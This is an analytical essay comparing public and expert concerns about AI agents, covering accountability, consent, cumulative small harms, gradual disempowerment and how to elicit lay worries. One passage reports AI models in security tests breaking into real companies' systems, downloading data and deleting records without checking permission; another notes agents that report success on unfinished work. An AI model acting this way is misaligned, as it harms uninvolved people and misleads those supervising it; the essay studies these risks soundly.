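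Ireland may be the most likely country to hold a national citizens' assembly on AI. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. The proposed question is how the country should deal with the changes AI brings to every sector. That subject is so wide that members would probably discuss who pays for an agent's mistakes only if the organisers put it on the programme.

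## Accountability and consent compared with the expert lists

Worries about accountability and consent appear in most of the evidence from the public, but are usually too general to match to an entry in a risk taxonomy. Each worry covers several threat models, and experts neglect some more than others. Much of the best material for judging them comes from the UK, where pollsters, regulators and lawyers all looked at AI agents in 2026.

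### Three ways accountability can fail

| Field | The user takes the blame | Nobody has to pay | A supervisor takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | The user's money or legal record | Compensation for a loss | The supervisor's job, reputation or freedom |
| From whom or what | The user's own agent | Several companies that each supplied part of the agent | An employer that wants a human to sign off the agent's work |
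| By which steps | The agent does something the user did not foresee; others hold the user to it | The agent causes a loss; each company points to another; the victim gives up | The supervisor has too many actions to check; one goes wrong; the log shows an approval |
| Who bears the loss | The user | The victim, who may be a user or a bystander | The supervisor, as well as anyone the mistake harmed |

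### When the user takes the blame

In a poll published in October 2026, the research firm Censuswide asked 2,000 UK adults how much control over their lives they would give an AI agent. According to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, 84% would allow moderate access at most. This figure appears to combine three different answers: 34% would hand over no control, 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks but authorise the more important steps themselves. Half of the respondents would therefore accept an agent that asks before taking important steps, although their approvals could later count against them.

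Only 14% worried that using AI could get them into legal trouble, though the figure was 21% among those aged 18 to 24. Jonathan Armstrong, a partner at Punter Southall, thinks the worry is justified. He expects users of AI systems to be held responsible for the consequences in most cases, even unexpected ones. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* gives a matching figure of one in seven, and adds that many people would blame the agent's designer rather than themselves.

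It is reasonable to hold users responsible, because they choose the agent, give it instructions and benefit from its work. If not foreseeing the harm were a complete defence, a fraudster could give an agent access to other people's bank accounts and claim not to have known what it would do. The threat model is therefore narrower than the worry and covers only users who took reasonable care but still have to answer for something they could not have foreseen.

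This route is missing from the main expert lists. The closest category in the MIT Repository mentions difficulty in holding anyone accountable, which is almost the opposite problem, since this user is very easy to find. But there is still little evidence that the route leads to serious harm, only a lawyer's opinion, plausible reasoning and small losses such as the $31 eggs.

### When nobody has to pay

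The best-known ruling on who pays for an AI system's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is about a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

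Air Canada refused the refund. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

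The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rejects the same argument for agents. According to its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report, agents are not legal entities, and organisations that use them stay responsible for personal information even if they try to blame the agent.

Moffatt at least knew whom to pursue, because one company owned the website, set the policy and provided the chatbot. Agents often involve more companies. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split between the company that developed the model, the one that built a system around it and the one that put the system to use. In the Lisbon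 case, the model's developer can say that the travel company wrote the agent's instructions, the travel company can say that the model misread the calendar, and the airline can say that it sold a valid ticket, and all three may be right.

The regulators also warn that consumers may not know which organisation to complain to. Some respondents to their consultation cited the Moffatt case as an example of how one agent's error can spread through connected systems and become hard to trace. It is a poor example because it involved a single chatbot and an obvious defendant. The case better shows how much effort a small claim takes. Although Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the ruling came about 15 months after he bought the ticket. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong week may have no comparable record of why it did so.

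English law offers such a traveller some help. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded existing rules, such as those on contracts, negligence and defective products, can deal with most AI harms. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement also says that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

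The traveller would therefore probably do better to pursue the company that supplied the AI travel agent. The DRCF points out that UK consumers have a right to services and digital content of a minimum standard, and that contract terms must be fair. Supplying the agent "as-is" may not protect the company. The company could still reply that "a week in May" was a vague instruction and that the traveller approved the result.

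Lawyers and regulators clearly know about this route, but no regulator or company seems to publish how many people lose money through an agent, how many ask for it back, or how many get it. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the legal remedies work for small losses, which people may not think are worth 15 months of effort.

### The moral crumple zone

Morosoli and colleagues saw the "moral crumple zone" as a danger for journalists who approve AI-generated news. The idea comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

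*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station among its cases. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made the operators think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators. Someone who supervises an AI agent can face a similar problem, because some agents report success on work they never finished.

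A more recent case shows that blame and payment can fall on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and that Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

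She had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a monitoring job where she rarely had to step in, and people are bad at paying attention in those conditions.

Regulators often recommend human oversight as a safeguard. The DRCF says that data protection law requires it for some automated decisions with serious effects on people, and that the involvement must not be "tokenistic". Careful review is difficult when there are many decisions. An employee who has to approve 300 actions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. That is enough time to check a delivery address, but not to reread the correspondence behind a disputed refund. The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively and suggests that they may need other agents to do it, in which case the human would be supervising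 the monitoring agents.

Scholars have discussed this threat model for years, but it has no obvious place in the main lists because they treat human oversight as a protection. OWASP's entry on misplaced trust covers a supervisor who approves too readily, but it treats the supervisor as the weak point rather than the victim.

The crumple zone is also a doubtful example of a lay worry. Participants in the Dutch focus groups on journalism mostly wanted the user of the AI to be responsible, and the researchers were the ones who raised the crumple zone. The OpenClaw user who expected to be the "fall guy" comes closer, but they were supervising their own agent, not an employer's.

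The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which already makes named executives at banks and insurers answerable for particular parts of their firms, could help. Unlike the employee with 96 seconds, an executive responsible for a firm's agents can hire more supervisors or reduce the number of approvals.

### Is a lack of accountability a risk?

Some experts would object that accountability is a condition of good governance and does not belong on a list of risks. On this view, people suffer from wrong bookings, leaked records and missed tumours, not from the lack of accountability itself. Taxonomies can already list those harms, so an entry for "nobody is accountable" would count them twice. The Delphi study is consistent with this view, since Saeri and colleagues discussed accountability sinks but did not ask the panel to rate them.

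The usual reply is that harms become more common if the company that could prevent them does not have to pay for them. Suppose that an agent books the wrong dates on one trip in 500, and that each mistake costs the traveller £400. The developer could add a second check of the calendar, which costs 10p per booking and reduces the mistakes to one in 2,000. On average, the check would save

(1/500 − 1/2,000) × £400 = £0.60 per booking,

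or six times what it costs. But if travellers bear the whole loss, the developer spends 10p and saves nothing. If the developer had to cover even a fifth of the losses, the check would save it 12p per booking and be worth adding.

Competition might have the same effect if travellers switched to more careful agents. But a person who takes four trips a year would encounter this mistake about once every 125 years, so customers can't learn from their own experience which agents are careful. They would have to rely on published error rates, and most agent developers publish little about their testing.

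The argument about incentives also applies to users. A traveller who always gets a refund has less reason to read the approval screen. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Sometimes that will be the traveller. A rule that developers always pay could therefore cause some mistakes while preventing others.

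The objection is right that a lack of accountability does most of its damage through other harms. That is a good reason to record it in every threat model, under "who bears the loss", instead of giving it its own category, so that no harm is counted twice. But it does not justify leaving accountability out altogether, as happens when a list has neither that category nor that field. Such a list does not distinguish a wrong ticket that the supplier refunds from one that makes a family miss its holiday.

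### Three ways consent can fail

People can object to an agent that acts without permission even if the result is good. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, asked a panel of members of the public about future AI tools that would monitor information and act on it by themselves. In *AI Powered Legal Services* (2026), the board reports that the panel was deeply uncomfortable with such tools, even when their actions helped the user. An incident database would not record such a case, because nothing went wrong. But acting without consent can also cause an identifiable loss.

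| Field | A forgotten permission | A tired approval | A bystander nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Private messages, files or money | Whatever the approval was meant to protect | Personal information, or the bystander's own computer systems |
| From whom or what | An agent with standing access | An agent that asks too often | Someone else's agent |
| By which steps | The user connects an account for one task; the permission stays; the agent later uses it for another purpose | Many harmless requests; the user stops reading; a harmful request gets approval | The user shares the bystander's details, or the agent enters the bystander's systems; the bystander finds out late or never |
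| Who bears the loss | The user and the people who wrote to them | The user or their employer | The bystander |

### Permission that lasts too long or comes too easily

Many agents already let people limit what they have agreed to. The ICO gives the example of an agent that can spend up to a set amount by itself and must ask before spending more. Some of the people it consulted thought users might give an agent access to more of their information gradually, as they see that it works properly. Others preferred to give broad access from the start, because an agent performs better with more context. Users who extend access gradually have more permissions to remember, although this approach sounds safer.

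What a permission allows can also change after the user has given it. Someone might let an agent read their email in March to find a flight confirmation. If an update in October lets the agent draft replies or build a profile of the user's friends, it isn't clear that the user has agreed to either. The ICO warns that future agents may reuse information for new purposes, and that complex data flows may make it harder to remove a person's information once they withdraw consent.

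Security specialists have thoroughly covered the risk that an attacker takes over an agent and uses permissions its user has forgotten granting. Nobody has measured the risk from forgotten permissions when there is no attacker, although it would be easy to measure. A supplier could count how many of its users' permissions have gone unused for six months and publish the number, or it could let those permissions expire.

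Regulators also recognise that people tire of approving requests. The DRCF calls this "consent fatigue" and suggests choosing carefully when an agent has to ask. It also describes the opposite problem, "bundling", where an agent collects personal data, compares products, accepts terms, pays and passes data to other companies without the user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. Solving one problem tends to worsen the other. If the agent asked about all five steps, a person who made three purchases a day would face 15 requests a day.

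People may read very little before they agree to something. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required members to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this and another alarming clause. People probably read a request to approve a payment more carefully, because it is much shorter and their money is visibly at stake, but they may not do so by the fifteenth request of the day.

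Consent fatigue is therefore a known risk that remains largely unmeasured. Suppliers could occasionally show users a plainly wrong request, count how many approve it, and block the action whatever they answer. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons that aren't in the bags into X-ray scans. But few suppliers publish their safety test results, so users might never learn the outcome.

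### Bystanders nobody asked

When the traveller gives an agent a friend's passport number, the friend has agreed to a holiday but not to the agent using their details. The ICO says that a personal assistant may need information about the people its user deals with. It also warns of "invisible processing", where people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights over it.

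UK data protection law does not generally require the friend's consent. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal information, and the law exempts what people do with it in their purely personal lives. The company behind the agent may still have duties. Organisations that get personal information about someone from another source normally have to tell that person within a reasonable period, but a company seems unlikely to write to everyone mentioned in its customers' inboxes.

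A bystander to an organisation's agent is in a stronger position. The ICO imagines a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant unreliable because of incorrect information. The tenant never chose to deal with an agent, but has a right to correct the information, contest an important automated decision and ask for a human to intervene. These rights help only if the tenant finds out that an agent was involved and can trace the source of the error.

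Avoiding agents altogether may not be realistic either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 70% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. The survey asked about AI in general.

The most extreme bystander cases so far come from safety testing. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model confused a real company with a similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company had not agreed to take part in a test, and its users were connected to the test only through the company.

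The bystanders also depended on the developer to discover the incidents and tell them. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but it did not discover one January incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, missed it. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

These incidents differ from everyday use because the models had instructions to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards, but one result bears directly on consent. The model that attacked the similarly named company had recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was a permitted target. When researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. However, it had almost never checked whether it had permission.

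Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added such a test. In a simulated version, the model responsible for the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic now measures the risk of break-ins by a model under test, but that risk is far from solved.

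Ordinary bystanders have had much less attention. The privacy categories on expert lists cover the friend's passport number, but there is little sign that anyone measures this kind of exposure. The lists have no clear entry for drawing people into dealings with an agent without telling them, as happens to the hotel clerk. Each instance does very little harm, which probably explains the omission and may justify it for a single hotel booking.

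### What experts already cover

Experts have noticed these problems too, and on several of these routes they are well ahead of the public. Accountability is one of the basic principles of UK data protection law, and philosophers and political scientists were writing about the problem of many hands decades before AI agents went on sale. All four regulators in the DRCF agree that agents fall under existing rules, and the competition regulator can fine a company and order it to compensate consumers. The regulators also have precise names for consent fatigue and bundled actions. In the Censuswide poll, by contrast, only 14% of people worried about legal trouble.

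This is convincing if "experts" includes lawyers and regulators, but most risk taxonomies are written by other people. A developer who works through OWASP's list will learn how attackers hijack agents but nothing about refunds. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed mostly thought of accountability as blame within their own organisation.

The British documents also have limited force. The DRCF describes its paper as a contribution to debate rather than policy, and the ICO says its report is not guidance. The Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. It is not law, although Legal IT Insider notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. Companies can learn the authorities' views from these three documents, but may have no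 new obligation to carry out tests or pay compensation.

The public's expectations also differ from what the law is likely to provide. After reports of AI systems breaking into other organisations during tests, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible. 56% chose the company that had built and deployed the AI, and only 7% chose the company whose systems it had entered. 64% also wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes. The question about responsibility concerned companies' own tests, so there was no ordinary user to blame, but TechRadar's report suggests that many people would blame the designer of their personal agent too.

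Armstrong expects the user to be held responsible in most cases, and the Taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will often not be liable. People who assume that the designer will pay may give an agent their bank card when they would otherwise have refused. This danger comes from the difference between what people assume and the likely legal position, so neither a poll nor a legal statement would reveal it alone.

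## Small harms that add up

A traveller whose agent books the wrong week soon finds out, but someone whose agent spends two cents every half hour may never notice, and would be unlikely to complain about two cents. Losses like this become serious only in total, so a method that judges one event at a time can miss them.

### How a threshold hides a total

A simple formula gives the expected total:

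total loss = number of events × probability that an event causes a loss × average size of the loss

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the last two terms in an example about medical advice from AI. If 1% of consultations give wrong advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A clinic that held 1,000 consultations would expect to lose $5 million.

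A severity threshold for single events is based only on the size of each loss. This works well enough for medical claims, because $500,000 is a lot of money. But it also excludes every risk whose losses are tiny and frequent, however large the total.

The next two examples are illustrative. One OpenClaw user complained on Reddit about paying for 48 routine checks a day for new work. The post didn't give the price of a check, so suppose that it was 2 cents. Every check costs money, which makes the probability 1:

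48 × $0.02 = $0.96 a day

$0.96 × 365 = about $350 a year

$350 × 100,000 users = about $35 million a year

No event in this calculation costs more than 2 cents, so a reviewer who ignored losses below a dollar would miss the $35 million.

Now suppose that an agent takes 20 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong:

20 × 365 × 0.001 = 7.3 errors a year

If the errors are independent, only about one user in 1,500 will get through a year without any. But 55% will see none in the first 30 days, so many people who try the agent for a month will decide that it doesn't make mistakes. The harm from the seven errors depends on what they are. At an average of $5 each, they would cost the user about $37 a year, roughly a tenth of what the unnoticed checks cost.

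Some existing rules set thresholds for single events. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If about 2.9 million users each lost $350 a year, together they would lose $1 billion a year, but the largest single incident would still be 2 cents. The law is meant for disasters such as AI-assisted biological weapons, not surprise bills. A single incident also gives developers a clear date from which to count the 15 days they have to report it.

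The severity scale in the Delphi study of AI experts avoids the problem in principle, because it covers all the harm from a risk over five years. Five years of the checks would cost $175 million, which counts as severe. But Saeri and colleagues concede that the scale's levels may be easier to imagine for security harms than for gradual social and economic change.

An obvious objection to the formula is that almost any nuisance looks enormous when multiplied by enough people. Also, only part of the $35 million cost may be a loss. Some users would happily pay 96 cents a day for an agent that is always ready, and the checks do them no harm. An analyst should count only what people would not have agreed to pay had they known.

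The formula can also show that a small harm stays small. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether shopping agents would pick the cheapest of otherwise identical products. When the price difference was slight, an agent running on GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest one about 9% of the time. If each miss costs 1% of the price, someone who spends $5,000 a year through the agent would lose $4.50. Across 100,000 such people, the loss would be $450,000, less than a seventieth of the cost of the checks.

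### Over time, across people and through interaction

Harm can accumulate in three ways, and members of the public describe some of them much more often than others.

| How harm accumulates | Example | What members of the public describe | What analysts infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time, for one person | Repeated charges; a skill that fades | Bills and supervision work, from experience; dependence and loneliness, mostly as fears | Yearly totals; the steps by which a skill fades |
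| Across many people | 100,000 users who each lose $350 | Widespread job losses, but seldom the combined cost of small everyday losses | The total for all users |
| Through interaction | Many agents that choose the same product | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The best evidence from ordinary people is about losses that build up for one person over time. OpenClaw users described charges they had paid and hours they had spent checking the agent's work. The evidence on loneliness and lost skills is weaker because people mostly raised these worries in surveys and discussions about the future of AI, often after the researchers had mentioned something similar. They also named the final loss without describing the steps that lead to it.

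Nobody on Reddit calculated the $35 million, since users see only their own bills and cannot know how many other people are paying for the same checks. A supplier could easily see the total, but has little reason to look for it if the charges are its revenue.

Interaction is different because the harm from one person's choice depends on what everybody else does. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post by an OpenClaw user who described something like this. The user pointed out that agents had made it easy to build things and asked, "who will purchase, given that building is easy?" An agent that builds an app in an afternoon is a great advantage to the only person who has one, but if everyone has one, the app may be worth nothing. The post gives a fairly complete account of how the harm could arise, but it is only one of 73,093 posts.

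Skills and human contact could decline in a similar way. If one person lets an agent handle messages to friends, the friends have less human contact too, and may start using agents themselves. If firms give all their simple work to agents, junior staff get less practice, and eventually few people will be able to check what the agents do. These steps are inferences. The public sources show that people fear losing skills and human contact, but not that they had this process in mind.

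An experiment by Allouah and colleagues provides some evidence on many agents making the same choice. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time in random positions, and told agents to choose one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler got no sales. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the market shares of the same products changed substantially.

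A stapler company could therefore lose its customers overnight because of a software update at another firm. The experiment probably exaggerates this danger, since the agents had no information about the buyer, and real people have budgets and favourite brands. The models it tested are also more than a year old. But *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews other early evidence that agents' purchases are more uniform than people's, and reports that researchers have done little work on how this would affect markets.

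The formula doesn't account for when errors happen, which matters if agents share a model and can all fail at once. Suppose 100,000 people use the agents that get 0.1% of their actions wrong. Together the agents take 2 million actions a day and make about 2,000 errors, which airlines and help desks can probably handle. If the shared model instead worked perfectly for 999 days and got everything wrong on the thousandth, the long-run average would still be 2,000 errors a day, and the formula would give the same total. But all 2 million errors would happen on one day, causing a crisis rather than a steady nuisance.

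### What researchers already say about slow harm

Specialists have written a good deal about harm that doesn't come from a single dramatic failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers much of the work on how agents interact. It divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should be competing. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. One of them, network effects, includes the danger that agents built on a few similar models will all fail in the same way.

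Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how errors build up. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5, an older model, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and used each new version to answer the questions. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so someone who compared two successive versions might have seen little wrong. Newer models would presumably lose less, but a chain of agents that summarise each other's work has the same weakness.

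Kasirzadeh applies the idea of accumulation to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh thinks this definition leaves out a second route, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

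Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into other systems, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

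The story still needs a huge cyberattack, which any list of catastrophic risks would include, but the slow damage explains why the world doesn't recover. Policy would then have to address that damage as well as protect the power grid.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She answers that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but this is less convincing, since the need for a warning system doesn't show that one would work. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

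*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could unfold slowly, without any shock. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, who spend their pay as customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials.

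If AI does most of the work, this need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, so each decision to replace people can make sense to whoever makes it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Rising output could hide the change for a long time. Fixing one part can also weaken another. State support for people who have lost their jobs, for example, can leave them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the future even if every AI system did what its user asked.

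The argument depends largely on whether people would use their votes and laws to keep control while those still worked. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries would make this very difficult. They give reasons but don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

A user who loses $350 to a surprise bill can switch the agent off, whereas under gradual disempowerment, eventually nobody could. Complaints about OpenClaw's charges are therefore not early evidence that humanity is losing control. However, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and that total would include what a user pays for 48 unseen checks a day.

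Some harms are larger than an unexpected bill but smaller than a catastrophe, such as a shop that closes because agents never choose it. The owner might not use an agent and so would not appear in a study of users' posts. The loss would also be too small to interest someone who studies existential risk.

### Whether databases and tests could detect it

Incident databases tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reviews 1,331 incidents involving children and AI from three public databases. It acknowledges that the databases probably under-count growing dependence and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single reportable event. None of the incidents includes a child's own account. Forum posts and interviews could fill some of this gap, because people can describe gradual harm even when they can't say exactly when it began.

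Even a database devoted to agents would not supply the numbers the formula needs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 336 public records of agent failures and warns readers not to treat them as failure rates. A record of one runaway bill shows that the problem exists, but not how many agents were running or how many overcharged their users.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked at how rules could account for repeated small events. They wrote criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. One was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation was serious enough to pass the threshold, so the case qualified only after the researchers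 grouped conversations with a common cause. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance already requires firms to group related incidents this way, but California's law does not.

Grouping only works for separate incidents. For harms that go on all the time, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit. Developers have the data to do this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations, though the users in them would not necessarily be misled.

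Such limits can let a harm become normal. A company that raises an alarm only when the rate jumps will miss a harm that was common from the start or grows a little each month. Gomez and colleagues also warn that companies will choose their own baselines unless someone sets common definitions. A fixed limit, such as a maximum share of a user's bill for work the user didn't request, would make the harm harder to get used to.

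Current tests of agents would detect small harms little better than the databases do. Most measure whether an agent completes a task, but Ma and colleagues note that a completed task may still have needed hours of supervision or left a mess for the user to undo. Tests that run from an instruction to a result also leave out the checks an agent makes while idle. Rare errors are easy to miss too. An agent that gets 0.1% of its actions wrong has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 100 actions.

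Safety tests have a different gap, because researchers often build them from attacks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates real incidents to find their causes, reports that most of the harm came from incidents without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* found a similar gap when it compared its records with a well-known set of attack tests. Its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, but finding that attacks are only part of the problem does little to promote those products. Hammond and colleagues add that developers test agents alone, although the agents will soon deal with each other.

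Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A tester could connect an agent to an empty account, leave it for a month and check the bill. Testing for interaction is harder, but researchers could put thousands of agents into a mock shop like the one Allouah and colleagues built and see which sellers stay in business.

Most cumulative harm is therefore unmeasured, though the expert lists include most of it. *The AI risk repository* has a category for multi-agent risks, covering agents that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and others for overreliance and the loss of human agency. Overreliance also ranks low, partly because the severity scale used is a poor fit for it.

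Charges for work that nobody requested are the exception. They have no obvious place among the 24 categories, but they probably don't need a new one, since consumer law already deals with unfair charges. It would help more if every agent's bill showed which task caused each charge. Users could then see what the checks cost, and suppliers could add up those costs.

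## How to elicit lay worries and test them against expert lists

A researcher who asks people about AI agents can suggest new worries to them or miss ones they already have. The studies of forum posts, focus groups and assemblies each avoid some of these errors and make others. The nine steps in the table combine their precautions. The first five are for getting people to state their worries, and the last four test those worries against expert lists and other evidence.

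| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose whom to hear, including non-users and bystanders | Nearly everyone in the sample uses agents, or nobody has been on the receiving end of one |
| 2. Ask an open question before showing any list | Many people leave it blank, or their answers repeat words from the invitation |
| 3. Give people concrete scenarios | People name only the harm that the scenario describes |
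| 4. Collect some answers privately | The private answers repeat what the loudest person in the group said |
| 5. Brief people and ask again | People drop worries that the briefing never addressed |
| 6. Have at least two people code the answers without seeing each other's work | The coders agree on common worries but not on rare ones |
| 7. Match the codes to a risk taxonomy and keep what doesn't fit | Nothing is left over |
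| 8. Return the threat models to participants and experts | Participants don't recognise their own worry |
| 9. Check the threat models against incidents | The researcher has searched only records that could not contain the harm |

### Whom to hear

People who already use AI are easy to recruit, but they are less worried than others. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 26% of weekly users see AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. A study of an agent's customers would miss everyone who was too worried to use it.

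Online recruitment excludes people who don't use the internet. In a survey by the UK's technology department, DSIT (2026), 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 46% of those aged 85 or over had. Someone who never goes online can still be a bystander, for instance if a relative uses an agent to manage their money.

A sample of "the public" may also contain many people who are close to the industry. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public with people who build AI, though 30% of its public respondents worked in other areas of technology. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other respondents'. But the sample was mostly European millennials, and the survey did not reach elderly people, rural communities with little access to technology, or anyone who wasn't fluent in English, so it can't show whether those groups have different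 worries.

Bystanders are the hardest to find, because many don't know they have dealt with an agent. Researchers could recruit them by occupation, since hotel clerks, medical receptionists and call centre staff are likely to get messages from other people's agents. Researchers could also ask users to name people whose details their agent has handled, and invite some of those people separately.

### How many people to ask

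Suppose that a share *p* of people hold a worry, and that each of them voices it with probability *q*. A randomly chosen person then voices it with probability *pq*, and the probability that none of *n* people does so is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. This gives

chance of hearing the worry at least once = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 5% of people hold the worry and all of them speak up, a study of 40 people will probably hear it:

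1 − (1 − 0.05 × 1)⁴⁰ = 87%

If only half of them speak up, the chance is much lower:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁴⁰ = 64%

The researcher would need 59 people in the first case and 119 in the second to reach a 95% chance, so getting everyone to speak has about the same effect as doubling the sample. The researcher also has to notice the worry, as van Rijnsoever (2017) points out in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*. If the researcher overlooks one mention in five, the 64% chance falls to 55%.

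Many interviewers continue until saturation, the point where new interviews add little or nothing, rather than setting a number beforehand. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one version of this rule, in which the researcher analyses about ten interviews and stops once three more have added no new idea. But a worry that one person in 20 would voice has an 86% chance of not coming up in three interviews, so researchers who follow this rule will often stop too early.

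Small samples work well for finding common ideas. If one person in five would mention a theme, 14 interviews have a 95% chance of revealing it, according to Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*. If only one person in 20 would mention it, the chance is 51%.

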